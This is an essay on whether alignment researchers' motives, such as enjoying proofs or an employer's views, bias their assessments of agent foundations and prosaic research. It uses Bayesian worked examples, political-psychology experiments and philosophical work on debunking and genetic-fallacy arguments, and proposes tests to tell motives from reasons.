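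The optimizer's curse is worst when the errors are large, and estimates of a moonshot's value have very large errors. A similar bias arises when the most hopeful newcomers are the ones who join a field, because most of them have overestimated its value.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before looking at this particular project. The less precise the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the formula is:

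adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

Here w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread.)

Suppose projects like these are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An advocate of a moonshot estimates its worth at 10 units, with an error of 3. Then w is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the adjusted value is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. A prosaic project has an estimate of 3 units, with an error of 0.5. Its w is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its adjusted value is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. The prosaic project has the higher adjusted value, although its original estimate was less than a third of the moonshot's.

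A skeptic who reasons like this cares only about expected value and doesn't object to failure. She can also believe that the moonshot's advocate is honest and careful. But someone who sees only that she turned down 10 in favor of 3 can't distinguish her from a person who can't stand long odds.

### Where the skeptic's prior comes from

The theorist's best reply is that the skeptic's prior can build in the status quo. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 imply that hardly any alignment project is worth more than 4 units. If the skeptic got those figures from the projects tried so far, most of which aimed at modest improvements, she has assumed that future projects will be modest too. An estimate of 10 is nine standard deviations above her mean, so she had almost ruled it out before hearing the argument for it.

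The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Error in the prosaic estimate | Moonshot, adjusted | Prosaic project, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

With a standard deviation of 1.5 the two projects tie, and with 2 the moonshot is clearly better. The bell curve may also give too little probability to very valuable projects. In many kinds of research a few projects produce most of the value, and a prior that allowed for this would usually discount very high estimates less.

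The last row of the table is probably the most important for alignment. An error of 0.5 is believable for an estimate of how much a prosaic method improves today's models, because people can measure that. It's much less believable for an estimate of how much the method will help with an AI system whose work no human can check. If the prosaic estimate is really as uncertain as the moonshot's, its value falls to 1.2 and the moonshot has the higher value, even with the skeptic's prior. A skeptic who gives prosaic work credit for precise evidence about an easier problem is making a mistake, whether or not it counts as status-quo bias.

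But theorists can choose a convenient prior too. The MIRI employee in the exchange about the burden of proof suggested that the two sides disagree because MIRI is impressed by how well reasoning from first principles has worked in science as a whole, while the average alignment researcher is more impressed by how badly it has worked in AI. Many people in AI have looked for a deep understanding of intelligence and failed. Both track records are real, but neither includes anyone aligning an AI system smarter than people, so neither camp can claim that its prior simply follows from experience.

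The way people estimate odds can also lower the estimate. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Pat asks Eliezer what his success depends on, then gives him an 80% chance of staying enthusiastic, 50% of writing fast enough, 25% of producing the story he imagines and 50% of learning as he goes. The product is 5%, half of Eliezer's estimate. Eliezer objects that the factors depend on one another, since an enthusiastic author also writes faster, and that he could succeed even if one of them went wrong.

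The same thing can happen to agent foundations. A skeptic might give a 20% chance to each of three steps: a useful theory exists, researchers find it in time, and AI companies use it. Together these give 0.8%. But if a useful theory exists, finding it may be fairly easy, and companies would have good reason to use a theory that clearly worked. If the second and third chances are 50% each, the total is 5%, about six times as high.

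Yudkowsky's conclusion that people should give up this kind of multiplication altogether seems too strong. Some plans need every step to work, and even a good theory is useless if it arrives after the dangerous AI. His alternative is to train one's intuition by betting often on things whose outcomes are soon known. That may work for fan fiction, but researchers who want to train their intuition about superhuman AI have nothing similar to bet on.

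### How promising did GPT-2 look?

Language models are the obvious recent example of a long shot that experts underrated. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a defender of prosaic work recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. The paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve as they grow, went almost unnoticed when it came out, and even GPT-3 got little attention at first. One of GPT-2's best-known outputs was a made-up news story about unicorns, and the commenter thought it had been unclear at the time whether this was a first step toward general AI or just an amusement.

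The commenter was defending experiments against Wentworth, whose research is largely theoretical. The commenter concluded that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like progress on the hard part, so Wentworth shouldn't dismiss prosaic alignment because it looks shallow. The commenter listed four kinds of work that might turn out well, including attempts to produce early forms of deception in today's models and studies of when neural networks cope with unfamiliar situations. Wentworth called all four, at least as people were doing them, "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI much smarter than humans, with a partial exception for one group studying how networks learn.

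In this argument it's the theorist who rejects the long shots. He thought a result should still matter after the rest of the problem has changed in unpredictable ways, and that these results wouldn't. Both people in the argument thought interpretability might meet that standard, and Wentworth said that with about ten times as much time as the world seems to have, the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. It would be silly to infer a fear of failure from the theorist's rejection, or from a skeptic's claim that theorems about idealized agents won't carry over to neural networks.

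Others disagreed about what the GPT-2 story shows. One asked why the commenter thought the old skeptics had come around, since linguists were still publishing papers arguing that a language model's behavior shouldn't count as understanding language. In a separate discussion, someone remarked that a theory of AI from the lunatic fringe had turned out to be right, even roughly about the dates, and asked whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, as the ancient Greeks were about heliocentrism. A moving Earth should make the stars appear to shift, but the Greeks saw no shift and couldn't have known that the stars were too far away for it to be visible.

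An accusation of bias depends on the answer to that question. An expert who gave GPT-2 little chance in 2019 was wrong, but might have reasoned well from what was known then. GPT-2 was also chosen as an example after it had succeeded, like the theories on Ngo's list, so nobody can estimate from it how often long shots succeed.

Unlike supporters of most alignment moonshots, GPT-2's supporters could soon test their idea by training a bigger model. Suppose a skeptic had started with the narrow prior from the worked example and heard an estimate of 10 with an error of 3. She would have valued the project at 1.9. If later tests had confirmed the estimate and reduced the error to 0.5, the same formula would have raised her valuation to 8.2 without any change to her prior. Agent foundations has no comparable test of whether its theorems help to align an AI system. Until it does, she would keep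 valuing it at 1.9, even if the theorists are right that it is worth 10.

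## What evidence could separate a motive from a reason?

A skeptic who has weighed the odds and one who can't bear failure turn down the same grant applications, and theorists are just as hard to tell apart. Suppose Ines, the logician who likes proofs, works alongside Ravi, who finds proofs tedious but has concluded that agent foundations is humanity's best chance. They read the same papers, apply to the same funders and argue with the same critics. When a two-year project fails, both start another. Ravi stays because he still thinks the agenda is promising. Ines may stay for that reason too, or because she would miss the proofs, and an observer couldn't tell which from her behavior.

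Evidence about motive therefore has to come from situations where Ines and Ravi would behave differently. Few of these arise in ordinary working life, but people could create some.

### The same problem in political psychology

Psychologists who study politics have the same difficulty, even though they have much better data. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that people who believe something because they want to believe it respond to new information much like people who believe it because of what they already knew.

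Many experiments on politically motivated reasoning use one of two designs. In "outcome switching", two groups read about a study with identical methods, but one group is told that the result suits their party and the other that it doesn't. In "party cues", everyone gets the same information, but the experimenter varies which party appears to endorse it. People tend to be less critical of information that suits their side, and researchers often conclude that a wish has distorted their reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that these designs often can't support that conclusion, because switching the result or the endorsement changes more than whether the reader would like the information to be true, particularly how well it fits what the reader already believed.

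A researcher can judge identical methods very differently depending on their results, as a motivated reasoner would, just by applying the rules of probability to her existing beliefs. In an invented example, she is 90% sure that training AI systems to debate each other makes their answers more honest. She reads about an experiment on the question and thinks there is an even chance that the experimenters were careful. Careful experiments get the right answer 80% of the time and careless ones 50%. A careful experiment would therefore favor debate with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a careless one with probability 0.5. If the result favors debate, she should now think it 60% likely that the experimenters were careful (0.74 divided by 0.74 + 0.5). If the result goes against debate, the same calculation gives only 34%.

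*Reasoning about climate change* concludes that a link between political identity and reasoning is not positive evidence of a political motive if the link disappears after controlling for prior beliefs.

The alignment dispute offers weaker evidence still, since usually nobody has even recorded what people believed beforehand.

There is also reason to doubt that cleverness alone makes theorists more prone to bias than anyone else. Some people suspect that very clever people, including the field's many mathematicians, are the worst affected because they are better at constructing justifications. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs, after they had seen new information, with the beliefs an unbiased reasoner would have reached. The more analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that analytic thinking made political bias worse. However,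 the experiment measured analytic thinking with a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which isn't the same as measuring a talent for logic.

### News that tells an unbiased reader nothing

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to rule out prior beliefs. He asked people in the United States factual questions with numerical answers. One was about the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and mentioned that the rate had been 54 per million in 2008. Participants had to give a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

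Each participant then got a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News. Suppose someone guessed 50 and the message says "higher". It came from True News if the answer is above 50, and from Fake News if the answer is below 50. The participant considers these equally likely, so the message is no clue to its source. An unbiased reader would therefore give the same estimate whether the message said "higher" or "lower", however strong their opinions about Obama, while a Republican who wants to believe that crime rose will trust "higher" more.

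About 1,000 people took part in Thaler's experiment in 2018. On political topics, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party than when it didn't. This effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, their trust in the messages fell between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

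This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, and it gives some idea of its size. A nine-point difference, roughly 62% versus 53%, multiplies the odds by about 1.45. In an earlier example, Ines put the chance that agent foundations would help at 1 in 20 but would have said 1 in 500 if she had found proofs tedious. Those odds differ by a factor of about 26, far more than one message produced in Thaler's experiment. Bias could still explain the difference if she had judged about nine separate pieces of evidence, each with a bias of that size and in the same direction.

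Somebody could run Thaler's experiment on alignment researchers. The questions might be how much debate improved the accuracy of human judges in an unpublished experiment, or what share of the papers citing the work on Löbian cooperation are about neural networks. The results would show whether researchers' wishes affect their beliefs about small facts that support or undermine a research agenda. But the method needs questions that somebody can already answer, so it can't include the question of whether agent foundations will help align a superhuman AI.

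### How much one observation is worth

Without an experiment, a critic has to rely on observing what researchers do. A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should count as evidence for one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

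Suppose a critic is trying to decide whether Ines stays in agent foundations for enjoyment or for reasons, and starts out thinking each equally likely. All the probabilities here are invented:

| What Ines does | Probability under enjoyment | Probability under reasons | Likelihood ratio | The critic now thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays after a setback | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 toward enjoyment | 56% enjoyment |
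| Leaves when a condition she announced in advance is met | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 toward reasons | 83% reasons |
| Stays although the condition is met | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 toward enjoyment | 64% enjoyment |

Staying with an agenda after a setback is poor evidence of a researcher's motive, though critics of theorists usually cite it. People with good reasons mostly stay too, because a single failed project is weak evidence against an agenda that everyone expected to be difficult. It is much more informative when a researcher announces in advance what would make them leave, and then leaves when it happens, because someone who was there mainly to enjoy the proofs would probably find an excuse to stay.

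The last row is weaker evidence against Ines than critics might expect. A person with good reasons may still fail to leave, because a new argument has turned up since she made the promise or because nobody else will hire her. On these numbers, leaving is stronger evidence that Ines has good reasons than staying is that she lacks them.

A critic also can't simply add up setbacks. If Ines stays after three of them, the ratios multiply to about 2.1 only if each decision is independent evidence. A sincere believer who stayed after the first two was probably going to stay after the third too, so the real ratio is lower. The result also depends on the critic's starting point. A critic who was 90% sure that Ines was doing the research for enjoyment, and then saw her leave as promised, should still be 64% sure.

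People will disagree about the numbers, but anyone who makes the charge should be able to estimate how likely the behavior would be if the charge were false. If a defender can plausibly put that probability at 0.9, the same as if the charge were true, the behavior is no evidence for the charge.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Ines could announce that she will leave agent foundations if, by the end of 2029, nobody has used one of its results to predict something new about a trained neural network. She should agree on the wording and a referee with a skeptic, because someone who wants to stay will tend to choose a condition for leaving that is unlikely to be met or easy to dispute afterward.

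A prosaic researcher can make the same kind of promise. Someone who designs evaluations could promise to change course if a model passes the tests and then does what the tests were supposed to rule out. A skeptic could name a result that would persuade her to fund a moonshot. Either promise works best if both sides think its condition has a fair chance of being met.

If the condition is met and Ines leaves, that is fairly strong evidence that she was following her reasons, although she might also have grown tired of proofs. If she stays, observers can ask what she has learned since she made the promise. In January 2024, MIRI explained why it had turned from research to policy. Because it gave these reasons after the change, outsiders largely have to take its word for what prompted it.

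### Views before and after joining a company

Researchers could test whether working for an AI company changes what people think of moonshots by surveying everyone who applies for a safety job there, before they learn whether they got it and again two years later. The first round would show how far the company attracts and hires people who already agree with it. The second would show whether the applicants' views changed afterward.

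The most useful comparison is between people who got the job and people who only just missed it. Suppose both groups start by giving agent foundations a 3% chance of helping, and two years later the employees say 1% while the others still say 3%. Something about the job probably caused the change. It might have been the salary or loyalty to colleagues, but employees also see models and experiments that outsiders don't, and they may have learned something from them.

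Two additions to the study would help separate motives from reasons. The researchers could include questions on which inside knowledge is no advantage, such as how convincing a published theoretical argument is. They could also question people again after they leave. If former employees return to their old opinions within a few months, knowledge is a poor explanation, because they haven't forgotten what they learned. Some will have left because their opinions had already changed, though, which would make the comparison less reliable.

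An experiment could isolate the effect of having to defend a position. Competitive debaters came to believe the side they were assigned to argue, but that alone doesn't show that they read the evidence in a biased way. Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a real ballot proposition and gave everyone the same four pieces of information about it. Some people learned their side before reading, and others only afterward. The order in which information arrives shouldn't affect what a rational person ends up believing.

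Among participants who learned which side they would argue after reading about the proposition, those arguing for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. Among participants who knew their side beforehand, the difference was almost 12%. Their beliefs had drifted toward their side as they read. In a separate experiment, participants didn't have to argue and instead learned which party tended to support a proposition. Learning this before or after the other information made no difference. Little and Nunnari suggest that motivated reasoning may be less common than people think and may arise mainly when people are arguing.

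A workshop could test in an afternoon how advocacy affects the way alignment researchers read evidence. Organizers would assign each researcher to defend or attack an agenda, telling half of them their side before they read the evidence and the other half afterward. The result wouldn't show that advocacy produced the opinions they already held.

### Changes in pay and funding

A pay rise doesn't make a research agenda more likely to work. If companies doubled salaries for evaluation work and theorists moved into it, that would show only that pay affects which work they choose. If the same theorists also came to think evaluations were more useful than they had thought before, that would suggest the pay had influenced their judgment too.

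When a large funder drops a field, people in it may reasonably wonder what the funder knows, so a decision to leave is hard to interpret. A decision to stay is also hard to interpret, since changing topics is difficult for scientists whatever they believe.

A lottery would deal with the first problem. Suppose a funder has 40 good applications for work on agent foundations and enough money for 20, and draws the winners at random. The result of the draw is not evidence about whether agent foundations will succeed. If the winners rate its chances higher than the losers do a year later, the grant caused the difference, either through wishful thinking or because the winners spent the year learning the subject. Asking everyone the day after the draw would largely rule out the second explanation. A difference by then would be hard to explain by anything but the money, although a bias that takes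 months to develop wouldn't show up.

### Proposals without names, theorems with two proofs

Funders could ask reviewers to rate proposals with the authors' names removed and each camp's jargon put in neutral language, and compare these ratings with ratings of the originals. If reviewers mark a proposal down once they learn it comes from MIRI or OpenAI, they are responding to its source.

Tappin and colleagues' objection about party cues also applies here. A name is some evidence of whether the authors can do what they propose, so a reviewer who is influenced by it isn't necessarily biased. The field is also so small that many reviewers would guess who wrote what. Hiding names is still worth doing if the aim is fairer reviewing, but the difference in ratings would be weak evidence about motive.

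A narrower version of the test would better suit the charge of intellectual appeal. Some theorems have both a short, beautiful proof and a long, ugly one. A researcher could have a computer check both, show each proof to half of a group of theorists, and ask them how useful the theorem would be for aligning AI. Since the theorem is the same, if those who saw the beautiful proof rate it as more useful, taste is probably affecting their judgment. They could object that a beautiful proof is often easier to extend to new cases. To avoid this problem, the question should be about the usefulness of this theorem alone. For prosaic researchers, the equivalent would be to present the same experimental result as either a striking demonstration or a dull table.

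### Predictions that someone can score

Researchers could also commit to predictions about AI systems, such as the chance that a method for detecting deception will still work on the next generation of models. Under a suitable scoring rule, people who claim more confidence than they have can expect a lower score. Thaler used one of the standard rules, under which a person who gives a statement probability *a* gets 100 × (1 − (1 − *a*)²) points if it turns out true and 100 × (1 − *a*²) if it turns out false.

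Ravi scores best on average, by his own estimate, when he reports the probability he believes. If he thinks a statement is 60% likely and says so, he gets 84 points if it's true and 64 if it's false, for an expected score of 76. If he says 80% to make his agenda look better, he gets 96 or 36, for an expected score of 72.

After a few years, a critic could check whether each researcher's wrong predictions tended to favor their own agenda. Someone who is wrong about equally often in both directions is just a poor forecaster. Mistakes that nearly always favor the agenda may still have a cause other than wishful thinking, because people choose an agenda and make predictions from the same picture of how AI works. A researcher who honestly but mistakenly believes that alignment is easy will choose prosaic work and also predict well-behaved models. But she should correct that belief as results come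 in, so errors that stay just as one-sided year after year are harder to explain without a motive.

This test suits prosaic researchers much better than theorists, because agent foundations implies very little about next year's models. A theorist might predict those models very well and still be wrong about the superhuman systems the theory is meant for. Good scores would show that researchers can judge evidence without bias on questions that are soon answered, but observers would have to decide how far to trust them on the other questions.

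### When a machine can do the proofs

Another kind of test became possible in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased AI model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Independent mathematicians haven't verified many of the claims. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised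 14 others.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. Suppose he is right and alignment theorists can soon use a model like this. Theory would become more tractable, since a question that once took a year might take an afternoon. It would also become less rewarding for anyone who likes finding proofs by hand. This would separate how promising theory is from how enjoyable it is, which nobody could do before because whatever made theory more promising usually made it more enjoyable too.

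Ravi, who only wants the results, should be delighted. He would give the model his open problems in order of importance and spend his own time on what it can't yet do, such as deciding whether a definition of agency fits any real AI system. He should also think agent foundations is more likely to succeed than before. If Ines is motivated by the proofs, she might save the best problems for herself or move to whatever the model is bad at. She might also lose interest and decide that evaluations were more important all along. That change of mind would be the strongest evidence of her motive, because her opinion of agent foundations would have fallen just as its prospects improved.

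This proposal is untested and has several weaknesses. The most serious is that a theorist may want to understand a result, not just know that it's true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. If people come to understand agency by working through proofs, then Ines has a good reason to do it by hand. To allow for this, theorists could list in advance the questions on which a bare yes or no would be valuable, such as whether any program of PrudentBot's type is the best possible one. The need for understanding would be a weaker reason for refusing to give those questions to the model.

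Theorists may also refuse on principle. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI, and many people in AI safety would prefer not to depend on a company they want governments to restrain. Giving them another developer's model would only partly help. Some people will also find that they enjoy directing a machine as much as they enjoyed proving things, and for them the test can't separate a motive from a reason.

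A version for skeptics may be easier to run. Take the skeptic who gave agent foundations a 20% chance at each of three steps, the second being that researchers find a useful theory in time. If machines that prove theorems raise the second chance to 50%, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to 2%. A skeptic who has always said that theory is too slow should then become somewhat less skeptical or explain why not. She may have a good explanation, such as that the same machines could also speed up AI research and leave less time for everything else, or that the slow part may be finding the right concepts, which theorem provers don't do. If her estimate doesn't change and she has no explanation, lack of time was probably never her main objection.

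Anyone who wants to try this should write down people's predictions and priorities soon, before theorists have got used to such models.

### What surveys have covered

Several groups have surveyed alignment researchers, but none of the surveys measures motive. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them in 2024, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results. A parallel survey covered the effective altruism movement, bringing the total to about 375 respondents. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the two groups' demographics, personality traits and opinions.

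Personality data can't show whether a taste for abstract ideas has distorted researchers' beliefs. Even if the data showed that people with this taste favor agent foundations, those people would choose it with or without the distortion, and they might also be the best suited to it. These data are also more than two years old, and the field has grown and changed so quickly that the people in it may now be quite different.

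*Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research separately for importance and tractability. According to the abstract, the most promising areas included tests for specific dangerous capabilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents. The survey records what experts think deserves support, and their answers could come from careful judgment or wishful thinking.

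Asking about importance and tractability separately is still a good idea, and it suggests a test of streetlighting. If people work on what is easy and then persuade themselves that it matters, they should rate an area as more important when it gets easier, even though the danger it addresses hasn't changed. A single survey can't show this, because easy areas may also get high importance ratings if researchers made early progress on important problems. Repeating the survey with the same experts every two years could show whether their importance ratings for an area rise after a new method suddenly makes it easier.

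A survey could ask researchers how much they enjoy their work and how likely they think it is to succeed. If those who enjoy it most are also the most hopeful, that would fit wishful thinking, but it would fit the reverse equally well, since many people enjoy their work because they think it will succeed.

### What people can know about their own motives

Asking researchers why they chose their agenda may not reveal their motives. In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked to explain a choice, people give a plausible theory of what would cause someone to make it, usually without noticing that they are theorizing.

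In a well-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked for a reason, nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no. The shoppers answered sincerely, but their ordinary idea of why people prefer one pair of stockings to another didn't include position.

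People can generally report what they feel and what they are paying attention to, and Nisbett and Wilson didn't claim otherwise. So there is no reason to doubt Slepnev when he says that agent foundations is fun. Nisbett and Wilson's argument applies to claims about what caused a belief or a decision. The former supporter of the field made such a claim in saying that enjoyment had delayed a change of mind, as did Ngo in explaining why he went to OpenAI. So does anyone who insists that enjoyment has never affected their judgment. These claims may be correct, but the people who make them are partly guessing.

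This problem also applies to critics. In several of the experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it, and were wrong in the same ways. A critic who says that theorists choose work for its elegance is relying on the same ordinary ideas about why people do things, with even less information about the people concerned.

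The experimenters could detect the effect of position only because the stockings were identical and there were many shoppers to compare. Questioning one shopper more closely wouldn't have revealed it, and questioning Ines more closely probably won't reveal whether her liking for proofs has made her rate agent foundations more highly. The theorem with two proofs might show whether this happens to theorists like her.

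## Does a researcher's motive bear on whether the research is worth doing?

A researcher's motive doesn't affect whether her arguments are sound, but it can greatly affect how much weight her opinion deserves. Suppose we learned that Ines rates agent foundations more highly because she enjoys proofs. Her theorems would still be true, but a funder who had backed the field mainly because people like her spoke well of it would have less reason to continue.

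### Working through the sum

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a listener who rejects a senator's reasons for an idea because the senator got the idea from a dream. The listener may be right about the dream, but the reasons could still be good.

Philosophers usually explain the mistake by distinguishing how somebody arrived at an idea (the "context of discovery") from what supports it (the "context of justification"). Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, notes that the distinction goes back at least to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach. Slepnev's enjoyment helps explain how he discovered Löbian cooperation, but the support for the result is a proof, which readers can check line by line even if they suspect logicians of self-indulgence.

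C. S. Lewis thought that people in his day committed a version of this fallacy constantly, and in the 1940s he named it Bulverism after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and heard his mother reply that his father only said so because he was a man. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis describes the method as assuming that a man is wrong, then distracting him from the only real issue, whether he is wrong, by explaining how he became so silly.

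Lewis compared the right method to checking someone's accounts. If a man thinks he has a lot of money in the bank, others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by working through the sum, not by studying his psychology. If they find an error, Lewis thought they could then use psychology to explain it.

Wentworth's essay on streetlighting may be acceptable by this standard if the arguments it links to are good. Alfour comes closer to Bulverism when he asks readers to examine why they want to object.

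Lewis also remarked that Bulverists try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" and that they themselves have reasons and not causes, as quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). A theorist does this if he attributes the skeptics' views to their salaries and his own to the arguments. So does a skeptic who thinks that theorists are in love with proofs and that she merely looked at the evidence.

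Lewis's advice works well for arithmetic, but it is harder to follow for alignment research, because most funders and newcomers have to rely partly on other people's opinions.

### Arguments and testimony

Facts about a person matter much more when people take her word for something. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* says that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still produce a valid argument, and a truthful person can make a mistake in reasoning. The legal scholar Barzun similarly thinks that in law, the origins of a principle are properly relevant when a lawyer reasons by authority.

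Claims about moonshots include both arguments and testimony. The claim that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot is a theorem, so nobody has to trust the people who proved it. An experiment is nearly as independent of the people who ran it, but readers usually have to trust that they did what they described and didn't leave out failed runs. Readers need little of that trust if the team publishes its code and data and someone else repeats the work.

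If Ines says "agent foundations is promising" and explains which problem a theory of agency would solve, and how, a listener can judge the explanation. If she doesn't explain, or if the listener can't follow the explanation and believes her anyway, her claim is testimony.

"This has a 1% chance of working" sounds more scientific than "this is promising", but a number alone gives a listener even less to check. If Ines estimates the chance of each step separately, anyone can check her multiplication, but each estimate is still her opinion.

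The skeptics' claims also divide into arguments and testimony. "Results about programs that read each other's code won't carry over to neural networks, because nobody can read a network's weights like that" is an argument that a theorist can try to answer. "I've followed this field for ten years and it's going nowhere" is testimony. The speaker's experience is a reason to believe it, but a weaker one if something might have distorted her judgment.

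### How much to discount an endorsement

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that an agenda is good, meaning good enough to be worth its cost. She has no time to study it, so she asks a researcher, who endorses it. How much this should move her depends on how often the researcher would endorse a good agenda and how often a poor one. The rates here are invented:

| Researcher | Endorses a good agenda | Endorses a poor agenda | Chance the agenda is good, given the endorsement |
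|---|---|---|---|
| Has no relevant motive | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Has some motive to endorse | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Would endorse it regardless | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The last column can be worked out using 100 agendas, of which 10 are good and 90 are poor. The researcher with no relevant motive endorses 8 of the good ones and 18 of the poor ones, so 8 of her 26 endorsements, or 31%, are right. The one with some motive endorses 9 good agendas and 54 poor ones, so only 14% of those endorsements are right. The last researcher endorses every agenda, so the funder learns nothing new from those endorsements.

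However strong the motive is, the funder's estimate never drops below her initial 10%. A motive removes support that the endorsement would otherwise have given, but it isn't evidence against the agenda. If she had raised her estimate to 31% after hearing the endorsement and then learned about the motive, she should lower it again, which can feel like learning something bad about the agenda. If she had never raised it, she has no reason to lower it. Critics who say "of course they think it's promising, they love this stuff" and then lower their own initial estimate are mistakenly treating the motive as evidence against the agenda.

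A motive to praise also needn't make criticism less credible. The researcher would have the rates of 90% and 60% if she endorsed whatever was put to her half the time and judged as well as her neutral colleague the other half. She would then decline to endorse something only when she was judging it, so her refusal lowers the funder's estimate to 2.7%, just as the neutral colleague's would. On this model, if Slepnev's liking for the field gave him a motive to speak well of it, that is no reason to discount his doubts about its usefulness.

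By the same reasoning, a skeptic's rejection of a moonshot is weaker evidence when the skeptic has something to gain from it. Suppose an engineer's employer would like her to dismiss agent foundations, and she therefore rejects 90% of poor agendas but also 60% of good ones. Her rejection should lower the funder's estimate that the agenda is good from 10% to about 7%, whereas a neutral skeptic's would lower it to 2.7%. If she would reject any moonshot, the estimate should stay at 10%. Her motive can't raise it above 10%, so a theorist who shows that every skeptic works for OpenAI hasn't given a reason to believe in agent foundations.

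Discounting only one side can easily skew a funder's estimate. Suppose a theorist endorses an agenda and a skeptic rejects it, each judging independently. If the funder takes both opinions at face value, with the neutral rates, they cancel and her estimate stays at 10%, as it would if she ignored both. If she ignores only the skeptic, her estimate rises to 31%, and if she ignores only the theorist, it falls to 2.7%. Her estimate can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten depending on whose motives she suspects.

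This changes what the funder should do only if it moves her estimate past the point at which she would fund the agenda. A funder who requires a 20% chance would support the agenda only in the first row of the table, while one who accepts 5% would support it in all three. For a moonshot, the starting estimate may be closer to 1%, and the three endorsements then leave it at 3.9%, 1.5% and 1% respectively. If the payoff is large enough to justify funding at 1%, she doesn't need an endorsement, so the endorser's motive doesn't matter to her decision.

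### Debunking arguments

Philosophers use the term "debunking arguments" for arguments that attack a belief by explaining where it came from. Korman's *Debunking arguments* lists examples about morality, mathematics, religion, color and time, among other subjects. Each moves from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a negative conclusion about that belief.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the usual form of a debunking argument. Its premises are that some process explains why a person believes something and that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Obvious cases are someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin and a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

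Applied to Ines, the argument is that she believes agent foundations is promising because she likes proofs, and that since her liking for proofs doesn't depend on which research will help, her belief is unjustified. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show whether agent foundations is promising. Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can't show a belief to be false, and that both sides of a dispute may hold beliefs that can be debunked.

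The premise about what explains the belief is much harder to establish than critics tend to assume. They must show more than that a motive played some part in how the belief came about. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no objection to relativity. Perhaps Ines read the papers on Löbian cooperation only because she likes proofs, and the evidence in them then convinced her.

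Or Ines may have started with a bad reason and found good ones later. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the ideas, it might have prompted him to look for good reasons, and he might have kept believing because of those reasons. The debunking argument works only if the disease also distorted his judgment of the reasons. In Ines's case, a critic would have to show that she accepts arguments for agent foundations that she would reject if she found proofs tedious.

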